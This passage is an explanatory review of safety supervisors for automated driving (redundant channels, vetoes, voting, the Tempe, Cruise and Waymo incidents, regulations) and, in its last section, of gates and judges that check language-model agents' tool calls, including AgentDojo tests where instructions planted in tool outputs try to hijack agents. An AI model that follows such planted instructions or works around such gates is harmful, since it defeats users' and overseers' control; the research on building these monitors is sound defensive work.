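The first of the six designs had a single unchecked channel. The second added a monitor that had its own world model and could trigger braking. The third used the fused world model. The fourth had one planner and three world models, and it overrode any command that broke the distance rules in Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The last two were Safety Shells with two and three channels.

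The table gives the results for missed objects and for a ghost pedestrian in the car's lane. A journey counts as finished if the car reached its goal in reasonable time.

| Design | One channel misses the object: crashed / finished | Two channels miss it: crashed / finished | Ghost in the second channel: finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | not affected |
| Braking monitor | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% |
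| Fused world model | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% |
| Three world models, one planner | 0% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 100% |

All the forms of checking prevented the crashes when only one channel was wrong, so they differed mainly in what the car did next. The braking monitor stopped the car and ended the journey. The design with three world models avoided the pedestrian in the lane but had no second planner to find a way around. The Safety Shell switched to a channel that could continue.

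The difference is clearest when the car detects a person who isn't there. The braking monitor made the car brake at 8 metres per second squared, while the Safety Shell's peak braking averaged 0.2 metres per second squared.

When two channels missed the same object, the third channel reduced crashes from 100% to none. This result follows largely from the set-up, because the researchers never gave the third channel the error. The tests show that the supervisor can use a correct third channel, but they don't measure how often a real one would be correct. Hanselaar and colleagues write that they know of no method to measure how different two channels are or how many errors they share. Given the shared faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment, designers shouldn't assume that channels share few errors.

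The third channel can be less capable than the others. In simulation it never drove faster than 50 kilometres per hour, yet the design finished at least 94% of the journeys in each group of tests with two faulty channels.

A later study, *Evaluation of the Safety Shell Architecture for Automated Driving* (2024), tested the design in a more realistic simulator. It reports that the Safety Shell was significantly safer than the individual channels and kept automated driving available more of the time.

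### Three real driving programs on the same scenes

The Safety Shell can help only if real driving systems make different mistakes. Fu and colleagues tested whether they do, using three programs that have driven real cars: Baidu's Apollo 5.0, a parking demonstration of Autoware.Auto, and Comma.ai's openpilot, which is meant for motorways. They ran the programs one after another in a simulator because running all three at once would have needed too much computing power. In every run, a script drove the car straight ahead, and fixed random seeds kept the traffic identical. The researchers compared each program's display with the simulator's record of where everything was.

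| Error | Apollo | Autoware.Auto | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Ghost object | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong position, size or direction | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong type of object | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong prediction of movement | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong drivable area | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong location of the car itself | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Apollo was the most capable program, but it detected a fast cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path. Autoware.Auto tracked the same cyclist from the edge of the junction. Apollo also overestimated the size of a vehicle ahead, which Autoware.Auto measured correctly. Finally, Apollo wrongly predicted that an oncoming truck would cross in front of the car. This error is weaker evidence that the programs complement each other, because only Apollo displayed predictions of movement, so a similar error by the other two wouldn't have been visible.

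The counts aren't a fair ranking of the programs, either. All three drove through city junctions, although only Apollo was designed for them. In this simulator, Apollo detected objects using only lidar instead of its usual combination of sensors.

The test was open-loop, meaning the programs' decisions had no effect on the car. If Apollo had been driving, it might have approached the junction more slowly and detected the cyclist in time, or it might have hit the cyclist. Shadow mode has the same limitation.

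The researchers could identify the better program at each moment because the simulator provided the true state of the scene. A supervisor in a car would have had only two conflicting world models, one with a cyclist and one without. The experiment supports the premise that different programs can be right at different times, but it doesn't test whether a supervisor can identify which one is right.

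Fu and colleagues used these results to design Daruma. Like the Safety Shell, it checks each trajectory against all the world models. It then combines these checks with conventional fault detection to give each channel a safety score. Daruma doesn't require the channels to agree, because different plans may both be safe, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

### Vetoes, votes and false alarms

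A channel can miss a real danger or report one that doesn't exist. Designers can reduce misses by giving every channel a veto, so that a single warning excludes an action. They can reduce both kinds of error by letting a majority decide, but then a lone correct warning has no effect.

Suppose each channel misses 1% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe situations, with independent errors. If any one of n channels can veto an action, the system misses a danger with probability 0.01ⁿ and raises a false alarm with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If three channels decide by majority, each kind of error occurs only when at least two channels are wrong, so its probability is 3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³.

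| Rule | Misses per million real dangers | False alarms per million safe situations |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Veto, two channels | 100 | 19,900 |
| Veto, three channels | 1 | 29,701 |
| Majority of three | 298 | 298 |

Each channel with a veto adds nearly 10,000 needless exclusions. Majority voting avoids these but misses 298 dangers instead of one. In 297 of those cases, two channels outvoted a third that had given a correct warning. Fu and colleagues give the example of a child crossing the road when one channel plans to stop and the other two plan to drive on.

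Most lone warnings are still false. If one check in a hundred involves a real danger, a lone warning from three such channels is correct about once in 9,800 cases. Under the rule p × C > E from the discussion of one-way vetoes, a car should make an emergency stop for a lone warning only if ignoring a correct one would do more than 9,800 times as much harm as the stop. Slowing down gently does far less harm, so much weaker evidence can justify it. If difficult scenes tend to mislead two channels together, correct lone warnings are more common than calculated here, and lone warnings deserve more weight.

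The Safety Shell vetoes a trajectory if it is dangerous in any world model. The veto limits disruption by excluding that trajectory rather than stopping the car. A channel that detects an object that isn't there can plan around it, and the resulting trajectory may be safe in every world model.

Real false-alarm rates can be high. In *Online Automotive Hazardous Scenario Identification*, Hanselaar, Venkatesha Prasad and Silvas (2025) used Daruma with two learned driving systems in a simulator. It identified 87% of the scenarios that a human operator considered hazardous, but the operator judged 48% of the hazards it reported to be unrealistic. The researchers attribute these false alarms to an overcautious world model in one of the systems. The comparison also showed that the other system didn't detect pedestrians at all. *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation* (Selva Kumar, 2024),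 an earlier study of the same pair, includes a scene in which both systems missed a bicycle, an error that no cross-check could have found.

Caution has drawbacks even when the alarms are justified. *SafetyNet* (2021) tested a learned planner with a layer that replaced its unsafe trajectories. The layer reduced simulated collisions by 95% but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%.

In crowded places, vetoes can lead to deadlock. At a partly blocked junction with many pedestrians, each world model may contain some object that rules out the other channels' plans. The car then stops and can't start again while the vetoes persist. Another planner may find a trajectory that passes every check, but adding its world model makes every check stricter. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest two ideas for future work: giving less weight to objects that only one channel reports, or asking a remote operator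 once the car is standing still. The first would weaken each channel's veto, so the car might drive towards a pedestrian whom only one channel had detected.

### Primary, guardian and fallback

Majority voting can also fail because driving decisions often have more than two options. If one system plans to turn left, another to turn right and a third to go straight on, there is no majority. The same is true of three slightly different estimates of where the lane runs.

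In 2024, Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems that employs Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, presented a way to choose among complete driving systems. A primary system proposes a trajectory and a guardian checks it. The car follows that trajectory if the guardian accepts it, and otherwise follows the trajectory of a fallback, which is another driving system.

For a yes-or-no decision, this gives the same result as a majority vote. Suppose the camera is the primary, the radar is the guardian and the lidar is the fallback, and each outputs whether to brake. If the camera and radar outputs match, they are already a majority. If they differ, the lidar output must match one of them, so using it also gives the majority result.

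For other decisions, slides from Mobileye give a theorem that if each part fails independently with a probability of at most ε, the whole system's error is of the order of ε². The system errs only when at least two parts fail. Either the guardian accepts a wrong primary, which has probability ε², or it rejects the primary while the fallback is wrong. The guardian rejects the primary when exactly one of them, guardian or primary, is wrong, so the second case has probability 2ε(1 − ε) × ε. The total is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority of three, which is again 298 per million when each part fails 1% of the time.

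Mobileye's rule can't reach a deadlock, because the guardian checks only the primary and nothing can veto the fallback. If the guardian rejects the primary, the car therefore follows the fallback even if it is wrong. The lane-change supervisor and the Safety Shell also check their alternatives, so they can detect that every option is bad. They then depend on an emergency action, which may itself be dangerous.

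The scheme can also override a lone correct warning, much as a majority vote would. If the primary and the guardian both miss a pedestrian, the car follows the primary even if the fallback has planned to stop.

### What carmakers use

BMW uses a related design in its Personal Pilot L3, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a "comfort channel" that normally drives the car using all the sensors together. Separate sensor channels each compute a safety constraint. If the car violates two or more of these constraints, the system switches to a safe fallback trajectory. The sensor channels vote on whether the car is in danger, so the design doesn't have to choose among several complete driving systems.

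The paper shows how such voting reduces the testing needed. In a simplified example, a camera, a radar and a lidar each watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. A cautious estimate puts their failure probabilities at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If failures are independent, at least two fail together in about 11 encounters per million. Testing the complete system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.

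The result of this calculation depends mostly on the assumption that failures are independent. If heavy spray made two sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, the failure probability would be about ten times as high. Werling and colleagues call the assumption a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate step for dependent failures.

Cars don't usually carry three complete driving systems, partly because of the cost. Boeing's 777 has three redundant channels for flight control, but Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, consider this too expensive for cars. They propose one full channel, a cheaper one with simpler algorithms and fewer sensors, and an emergency channel that in its simplest form stops the car without using any sensors.

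An industry working group had a similar preference. Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) summarises the group's comparison, in which the most suitable designs all combined a system that drives, a checker and a fallback. A key difficulty, according to the group, is making these parts sufficiently independent.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) also applies the idea within perception. A voter compares the outputs of several learned perception models and excludes any model whose output deviates strongly from the others. A simpler path without AI serves as the fallback. The voting should remove many false detections, but if only one model detects a pedestrian, the voter may exclude that model even though it is right.

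## When the emergency action is missing or harmful

The lane-change rules make the emergency action the last choice and set no conditions for it. In three incidents with self-driving cars, such an action came too late, did harm itself, or caused trouble when many cars took it together.

Engineers and regulators use the term minimal risk condition for the state a car should reach when it can't or shouldn't continue its journey. This is usually a standstill in a place where a crash is unlikely. The minimal risk manoeuvre is whatever the car does to get there, such as slowing to a stop in its lane or pulling over to the kerb. "Minimal" means the lowest risk the car can achieve at the time, which may still be high.

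### Tempe, 2018: a car that wasn't allowed to brake hard

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

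| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | The radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification alternated between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The system classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
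| 1.2 | 43 mph | It predicted a bicycle directly ahead, too close to steer around, and began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The wait ended, an alarm sounded, and the system planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new, stationary object even though she was walking. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

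Uber called the one-second wait "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. During the wait, the system checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but got no alert when the wait began. If the danger remained after a second, the car could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but only if that would prevent the collision. If it would not, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

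Uber's reason was that the system might brake violently for dangers that didn't exist. The company had some grounds for concern, since in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind.

Uber's one-second wait left almost no chance that braking would still be enough. A car at 43 mph that needs exactly 7 metres per second squared to stop before a fixed obstacle is about 27 metres away from it. A second later it is about 7 metres away and would need 25 metres per second squared, far more than a car's brakes can deliver. The system could then brake hard only if the obstacle had moved or the first assessment had been wrong. The Safety Shell's wait ends while an emergency stop is still possible, whereas Uber's began when the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision.

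A rough calculation shows how much each restriction mattered. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the wait began.

| Braking from that moment | Approximate result, if the woman had stood still |
|---|---|
| As it happened | impact at 39 mph |
| Within both of Uber's limits | impact at just over 30 mph |
| 7 metres per second squared at once | impact at 17 mph |
| 9 metres per second squared at once, about what the road and tyres allowed | stop less than 2 metres short |

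The last row is optimistic because real brakes don't reach full force instantly. With a 0.2-second delay, the car would have hit her at about 14 mph. Braking would also have given her more time to walk clear. Removing only the wait would have helped just a little, because braking was limited in how quickly it could build up, and the build-up would have taken most of the remaining time.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other. The brake module also had no rule for choosing between the two systems' commands if both sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car would have avoided her in 17 versions and hit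 her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these figures are a best case.

With both kinds of automatic braking restricted, the operator was the last resort. In the roughly half hour that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked back at the road about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

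Both findings are fair, but they concern different parts of the design. The operator should have been watching, and Uber should not have relied on her without a way to confirm that she was. If the emergency action depends on a person, the car should not drive itself unless that person is ready to act. After the crash, Uber changed its system to brake as hard as permitted even when braking couldn't prevent a collision, and made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving.

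### San Francisco, 2023: a pull-over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Chevrolet Bolt operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, did brake for a pedestrian. It caused some of the worst harm afterwards. The Autopian (2024) and Fortune (2024) describe the following sequence:

1. A Nissan with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.
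2. The Cruise car detected her and braked, but ran over her and stopped with her underneath.
3. Its software classified the crash as a side impact.
4. It then began a pull-over manoeuvre and dragged her about 20 feet.

She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. These errors led it to move on when it should have made an emergency stop.

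Pulling over is often sensible after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second crash and its passengers can get out more safely at the kerb. The rule was wrong in this situation because moving the car is safe only if nobody is under it or against it, and the software had not established that. It relied on a description of the crash from a perception system that had just made an error.

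Wan and colleagues' strict policy, which permits only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the data, would have excluded the pull-over. The car had detected a person immediately before a collision but had no reliable position for her afterwards, so she could have been under the car. Standing still would have been acceptable whether or not she was there, apart from the effect on traffic.

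The car also had little to gain by moving quickly. If dragging someone does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane until a remote operator checks the camera images, the car should wait whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds one in 10,000. When a pedestrian disappears from view during a collision, the chance is far higher than that.

Verifying an escape manoeuvre in advance, as Pek and Althoff's checker does, wouldn't solve this problem by itself. A collision changes the situation for which the checker approved the manoeuvre, and may damage the sensors or brakes. The car needs a new check after the impact, and that check should require stronger evidence for moving than for staying put.

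The same incident shows why regulators need an accurate account of what an emergency action did. Fortune reports that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. According to Cruise, Quinn Emanuel found that staff played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, but they didn't mention it. The firm found no proof that they intended to deceive anyone. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, which is a reason for caution about its conclusions on the companies' conduct. California withdrew Cruise's permission to run driverless cars, and GM halted the robotaxi service.

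### San Francisco, 2025: many cars waiting at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic signals. Waymo robotaxis stopped in traffic lanes and at junctions, which became a problem for the whole city even though no single car had to do anything dangerous.

A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes it also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for an answer before proceeding. Waymo (2026) gave times for the main events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency services as well, adds what first responders encountered on the streets.

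| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The cars begin to detect dark signals and cope with them |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers take longer |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher asks Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
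| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the commission's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. These stops totaled at least 53 hours. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops rather than cars.

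The count of 1,593 stops also overstates the effect of the dark signals, because it includes waits caused by ordinary congestion. The city recorded 42 separate incidents involving self-driving cars from 2 p.m. to midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but it probably missed some because staff were busy with the emergency. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes.

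Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked during smaller outages.

An invented example shows why such a precaution can fail suddenly. Suppose 800 cars each drive for 30 minutes between requests during a blackout, and the remote assistants can answer 1,200 requests an hour. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 1,600. The backlog therefore grows until 600 cars are driving, which together send 1,200 requests an hour, and 200 are waiting, each for about ten minutes. Every car beyond the first 600 adds one stopped car, so if the company doubles its fleet to 1,600 without adding assistants, 1,000 cars are waiting, each for about 50 minutes.

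Stopped cars can also lengthen the queue by blocking others. Stanford CIS points out that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so operators may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," said Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist, in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

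Waymo's hotline for first responders was also overloaded. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. They had the same problem on 8 June 2025, when five calls lasting 38 minutes brought no effective response. A remote assistant, a hotline and a retrieval crew can each deal with one stopped car, but a blackout creates demand for all three at once.

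Waymo has since addressed the cause of this particular backlog by adding an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. In its filing, the company argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking. San Francisco wanted mandatory emergency plans that scale with fleet size. The city has the stronger argument, because a larger fleet can send more requests at once, so a plan that works for 600 cars may fail for 800.

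Later events also support the city's position. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic on 4 July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked streets for hours. Waiting uses energy, so a supervisor that lets a car wait has to keep enough charge in reserve to move it afterwards. After the incident, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events, according to *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 News, 2026). Marking areas without electricity also doesn't help cars that run into floods. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service again in November, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams.

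On 14 August 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission nevertheless let Waymo expand its service to larger parts of Northern and Southern California by approving its updated passenger safety plan (CPUC, 2026).

### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for systems that keep a car in its lane without constant driver supervision. It came into force in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties. Amendments described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the maximum speed to 130 kilometres per hour and added provisions on lane changes, minimal risk manoeuvres and responses to emergency vehicles.

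The regulation treats an imminent collision separately from a journey that can't continue. According to the definitions quoted in WordDisk's *Collision avoidance features*, a collision risk is imminent if braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can't avoid it. The car must then perform an emergency manoeuvre to avoid or mitigate the collision. Uber's design, which predates the regulation, would not have met the definition of an emergency manoeuvre because it ruled out hard braking for mitigation.

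The regulation requires the car to stop after a detectable collision. The Cruise car stopped before it pulled over, so this requirement alone would not have prevented the dragging. A rule for such cases also has to state what the car must establish before it moves again.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. One of them, UN Regulation 185, covers cars, buses and lorries. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a May 2026 proposal revised its fallback requirements, replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new wording fits the San Francisco incidents better, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may reduce one risk without reaching the lowest risk available.

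California's new rules deal more directly with many cars stopping at once. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several requirements and powers:

- Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can close an area to self-driving cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.
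- Companies must report when their vehicles become immobilised.
- The department can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which it operates.

The provisions on emergency response took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). A 30-second answer would greatly improve on the December blackout, when one call to the hotline lasted 53 minutes. An order to leave an area is less useful if the cars can't move or receive it, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks. Companies therefore need to show that their cars can clear a street when the usual connection is down.

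The state's test for a commercial permit also covers harm after a first impact. Testing must satisfy the department that the system poses no unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury", as quoted by Inside Global Tech. The rules don't define "unreasonable risk", so the department has wide discretion in applying this test to a manoeuvre like Cruise's.

### Why stopping is still a good default

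Stopping is still a better last resort than continuing to drive. Driving safely requires a correct plan, which the supervisor doesn't have. A stopped car can obstruct others or be hit, but it can't run into anyone. Hard braking was the missing action in Tempe, and the Cruise car would have done less harm if it had stayed where it first stopped. Even in the blackout, a car that guessed wrong at a dark junction could have killed someone within seconds.

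Waymo has also had trouble because its cars were not cautious enough. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned them from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, one of several such incursions. Stopping before the closure would have been better.

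Whether an emergency stop is safe depends mostly on where the car would stop. A level crossing, a flooded underpass and the exit of a fire station are all bad places to stop, and designers can mark many such places on a map in advance. The car should then avoid entering one unless it can see a way out, as careful drivers do at level crossings. If it has already stopped in a bad place, leaving is a new action that needs its own check for people and obstacles. If that check fails, the car should stay put while the operator sends someone to move it.

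For a fleet, the operator also has to act before many cars need the last resort. In the queue example, recalling 200 of the 800 cars at the first sign of a blackout would leave 600, about the most the assistants could serve. Waymo's new alert could trigger such a recall. On the day of the blackout, Waymo suspended service almost an hour after requests began to pile up. By then, many of the cars it wanted to park were stopped in traffic.

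## Checking actions proposed by language models

A language model working as an agent calls software tools to send emails, transfer money or delete files, and some models direct robots. A supervisor can check each of these actions before it happens, as it would check a car's lane change, but the checks are harder to write. A car has a short list of possible manoeuvres, whereas an agent can send any text to any address. Whether an action is unsafe also often depends on its meaning, since the same transfer can pay an invoice or a fraudster. Many tasks lack a safe fallback like braking, because stopping halfway can be worse than finishing.

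### Ruling on each tool call

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which policies such a supervisor can enforce. Ray calls the supervisor a gate. Before each tool call runs, the gate allows it, blocks it or replaces it, based on the proposed call and the calls that have already run.

Ray's running example is an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules:

- It never transfers more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day.
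- It sends nothing after the user has revoked its access.
- It never emails personal data to anyone outside an approved list.

The gate can check the first two rules exactly. For the first, it keeps a running total for every combination of recipient and date, and blocks a transfer if the total plus the new amount would exceed the cap. With an invented cap of 500 dollars, it works like this:

| Proposed transfer | Total so far | Total if allowed | Decision |
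|---|---|---|---|
| 300 to Ana | 0 | 300 | allow |
| 250 to Ana | 300 | 550 | block |
| 200 to Ana | 300 | 500 | allow |
| 400 to Ben | 0 | 400 | allow |
| 50 to Ana, next day | 0 | 50 | allow |

The blocked 250 dollars don't count towards Ana's total, because they never left the account. The date must come from a trusted clock, not from the agent, for the same reason that a supervisor shouldn't rely on a variant's explanations without independent grounds. The rule limits only the total paid to each recipient. An agent could pay 400 dollars to each of twenty wrong recipients and still comply, so a designer who wants to limit the overall loss also needs a total across all recipients.

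Ray requires that the calls a gate lets through never break the policy, and that the gate never interfere with an agent that complies. Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements only if every violation happens at a definite call and the gate has enough memory to recognise that call. The cap qualifies because each violation happens at the particular transfer that exceeds it.

Ray's gate can't enforce the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate allows a payment and no confirmation ever comes, it can't retrieve the money. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped an agent that would have confirmed. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce this policy, but Ray's gate must allow or block the payment immediately. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by reversing the order. The policy "no payment before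 its confirmation" is enforceable because any violation happens at the payment itself.

Designers also want to know whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can always answer this if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up and can be tested for zero. A program can always answer it for rules like the cap, which use totals that only rise and compare each one with a fixed number. All totals above the cap are equivalent, and one recipient's total doesn't affect another's, so software has to examine only one recipient and a limited number of totals. The Datalog hammer similarly saves work by testing one speed per interval.

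### Rules that depend on meaning

For the third rule, the gate needs a judge, usually another language model, because a counter cannot detect personal data in an email. The judge scores how likely a call is to break the policy, and the gate blocks any call whose score reaches a threshold. With a lower threshold, the gate misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless calls.

To set the threshold, designers collect n calls known to break the policy and have the judge score them. If they accept a probability δ of missing a violation, they use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, where k is (n + 1) × δ rounded down. With 99 examples and δ = 5%, that is the fifth-lowest score. The probability of missing a violation is then at most δ on average, provided future violations resemble the examples.

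With fewer than 19 examples, k is zero at δ = 5%, and the gate must block everything. If an agent takes 20 steps per task and the designers want a 5% limit for the whole task, the simplest method divides the 5% among the steps and needs at least 399 examples. Ray also gives a method that avoids this division, but it needs examples of whole tasks.

Ray's own tests used 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. Of these, 97 were legitimate tasks and 35 were instructions that an attacker might plant in a web page or email. Ray used half of the 35 for calibration, which was too few for a 5% target, so all 23 judges had to block everything. With a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks.

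These judges saw only the instructions. In another test, Ray gave judges 123 tool calls, each with two histories. Both histories contained an identically worded instruction, but in one it came from the user and in the other it came from a tool's output, which had no authority. A judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. One with 3 billion did so in only 15 and gave both versions the same score in the rest. A gate therefore needs both a record of where each instruction came from and a judge that can use it.

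### What blocking does to the agent

After a gate blocks an action, the agent usually continues and may try something else. Designers therefore can't work out a gate's effect from logs of the agent running without one. Shadow mode has the same limitation. Ray measured the effect directly by putting a small agent through 949 AgentDojo test runs containing planted instructions, once without a gate and once with each of two gates.

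| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, higher threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks, but only by blocking nearly four in five calls. On the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the stricter gate reduced the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. The more lenient gate interfered little with the tasks, but its effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance.

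Ray then compared individual runs in a repeat of 389. The stricter gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with it. For the lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the additional successes to blocks that led the agent to act differently afterward. Some may reflect variation between runs, since the counts without a gate also differed slightly between the repeat and the original. Either way, a designer who counted only the stopped attacks would overestimate the benefit.

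### When refusing isn't safe

Ray's proofs assume that blocking a call is harmless. This is reasonable when the call would send an email, but a car keeps moving when a steering command is blocked. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues argue that a safety layer for agents should therefore be able to recover as well as refuse.

One test shows how an ordinary action can make recovery impossible. A shopping agent has a cart of seven items costing 469.89 dollars. It must bring the total below 50 dollars before checkout and can remove at most five items. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters began by removing items priced at 68.50, 23.95 and 14.47 dollars. It then had two removals left, and even taking out the two most expensive items would have left 50.99 dollars. The third removal looked harmless because it lowered the total, but it put the target out of reach. The agent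 finished with a total of 118.98 dollars.

Pandya and colleagues' safety layer, ReGuard, consists of a monitor and a recovery policy, which they trained together in simulation using the outcome of each run instead of labels for individual actions. The monitor does the job of Simplex's decision module, but nobody has proved it correct. ReGuard met the budget for seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. Three smaller Llama models met it for four or five.

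In another experiment, language models steered a simulated car around obstacles at constant speed. A guard that could only stop had the fewest crashes because stopping ended the simulation, but it didn't help more cars reach the goal. ReGuard got the most cars to the goal. Adding a recovery policy to a monitor that predicted only immediate crashes helped little, because the monitor intervened too late.

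When ReGuard's recovery policy controlled the entire run, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%, so it is far from a certified fallback. Training it also requires a simulator that reliably reports harm, and few such simulators exist for office work.

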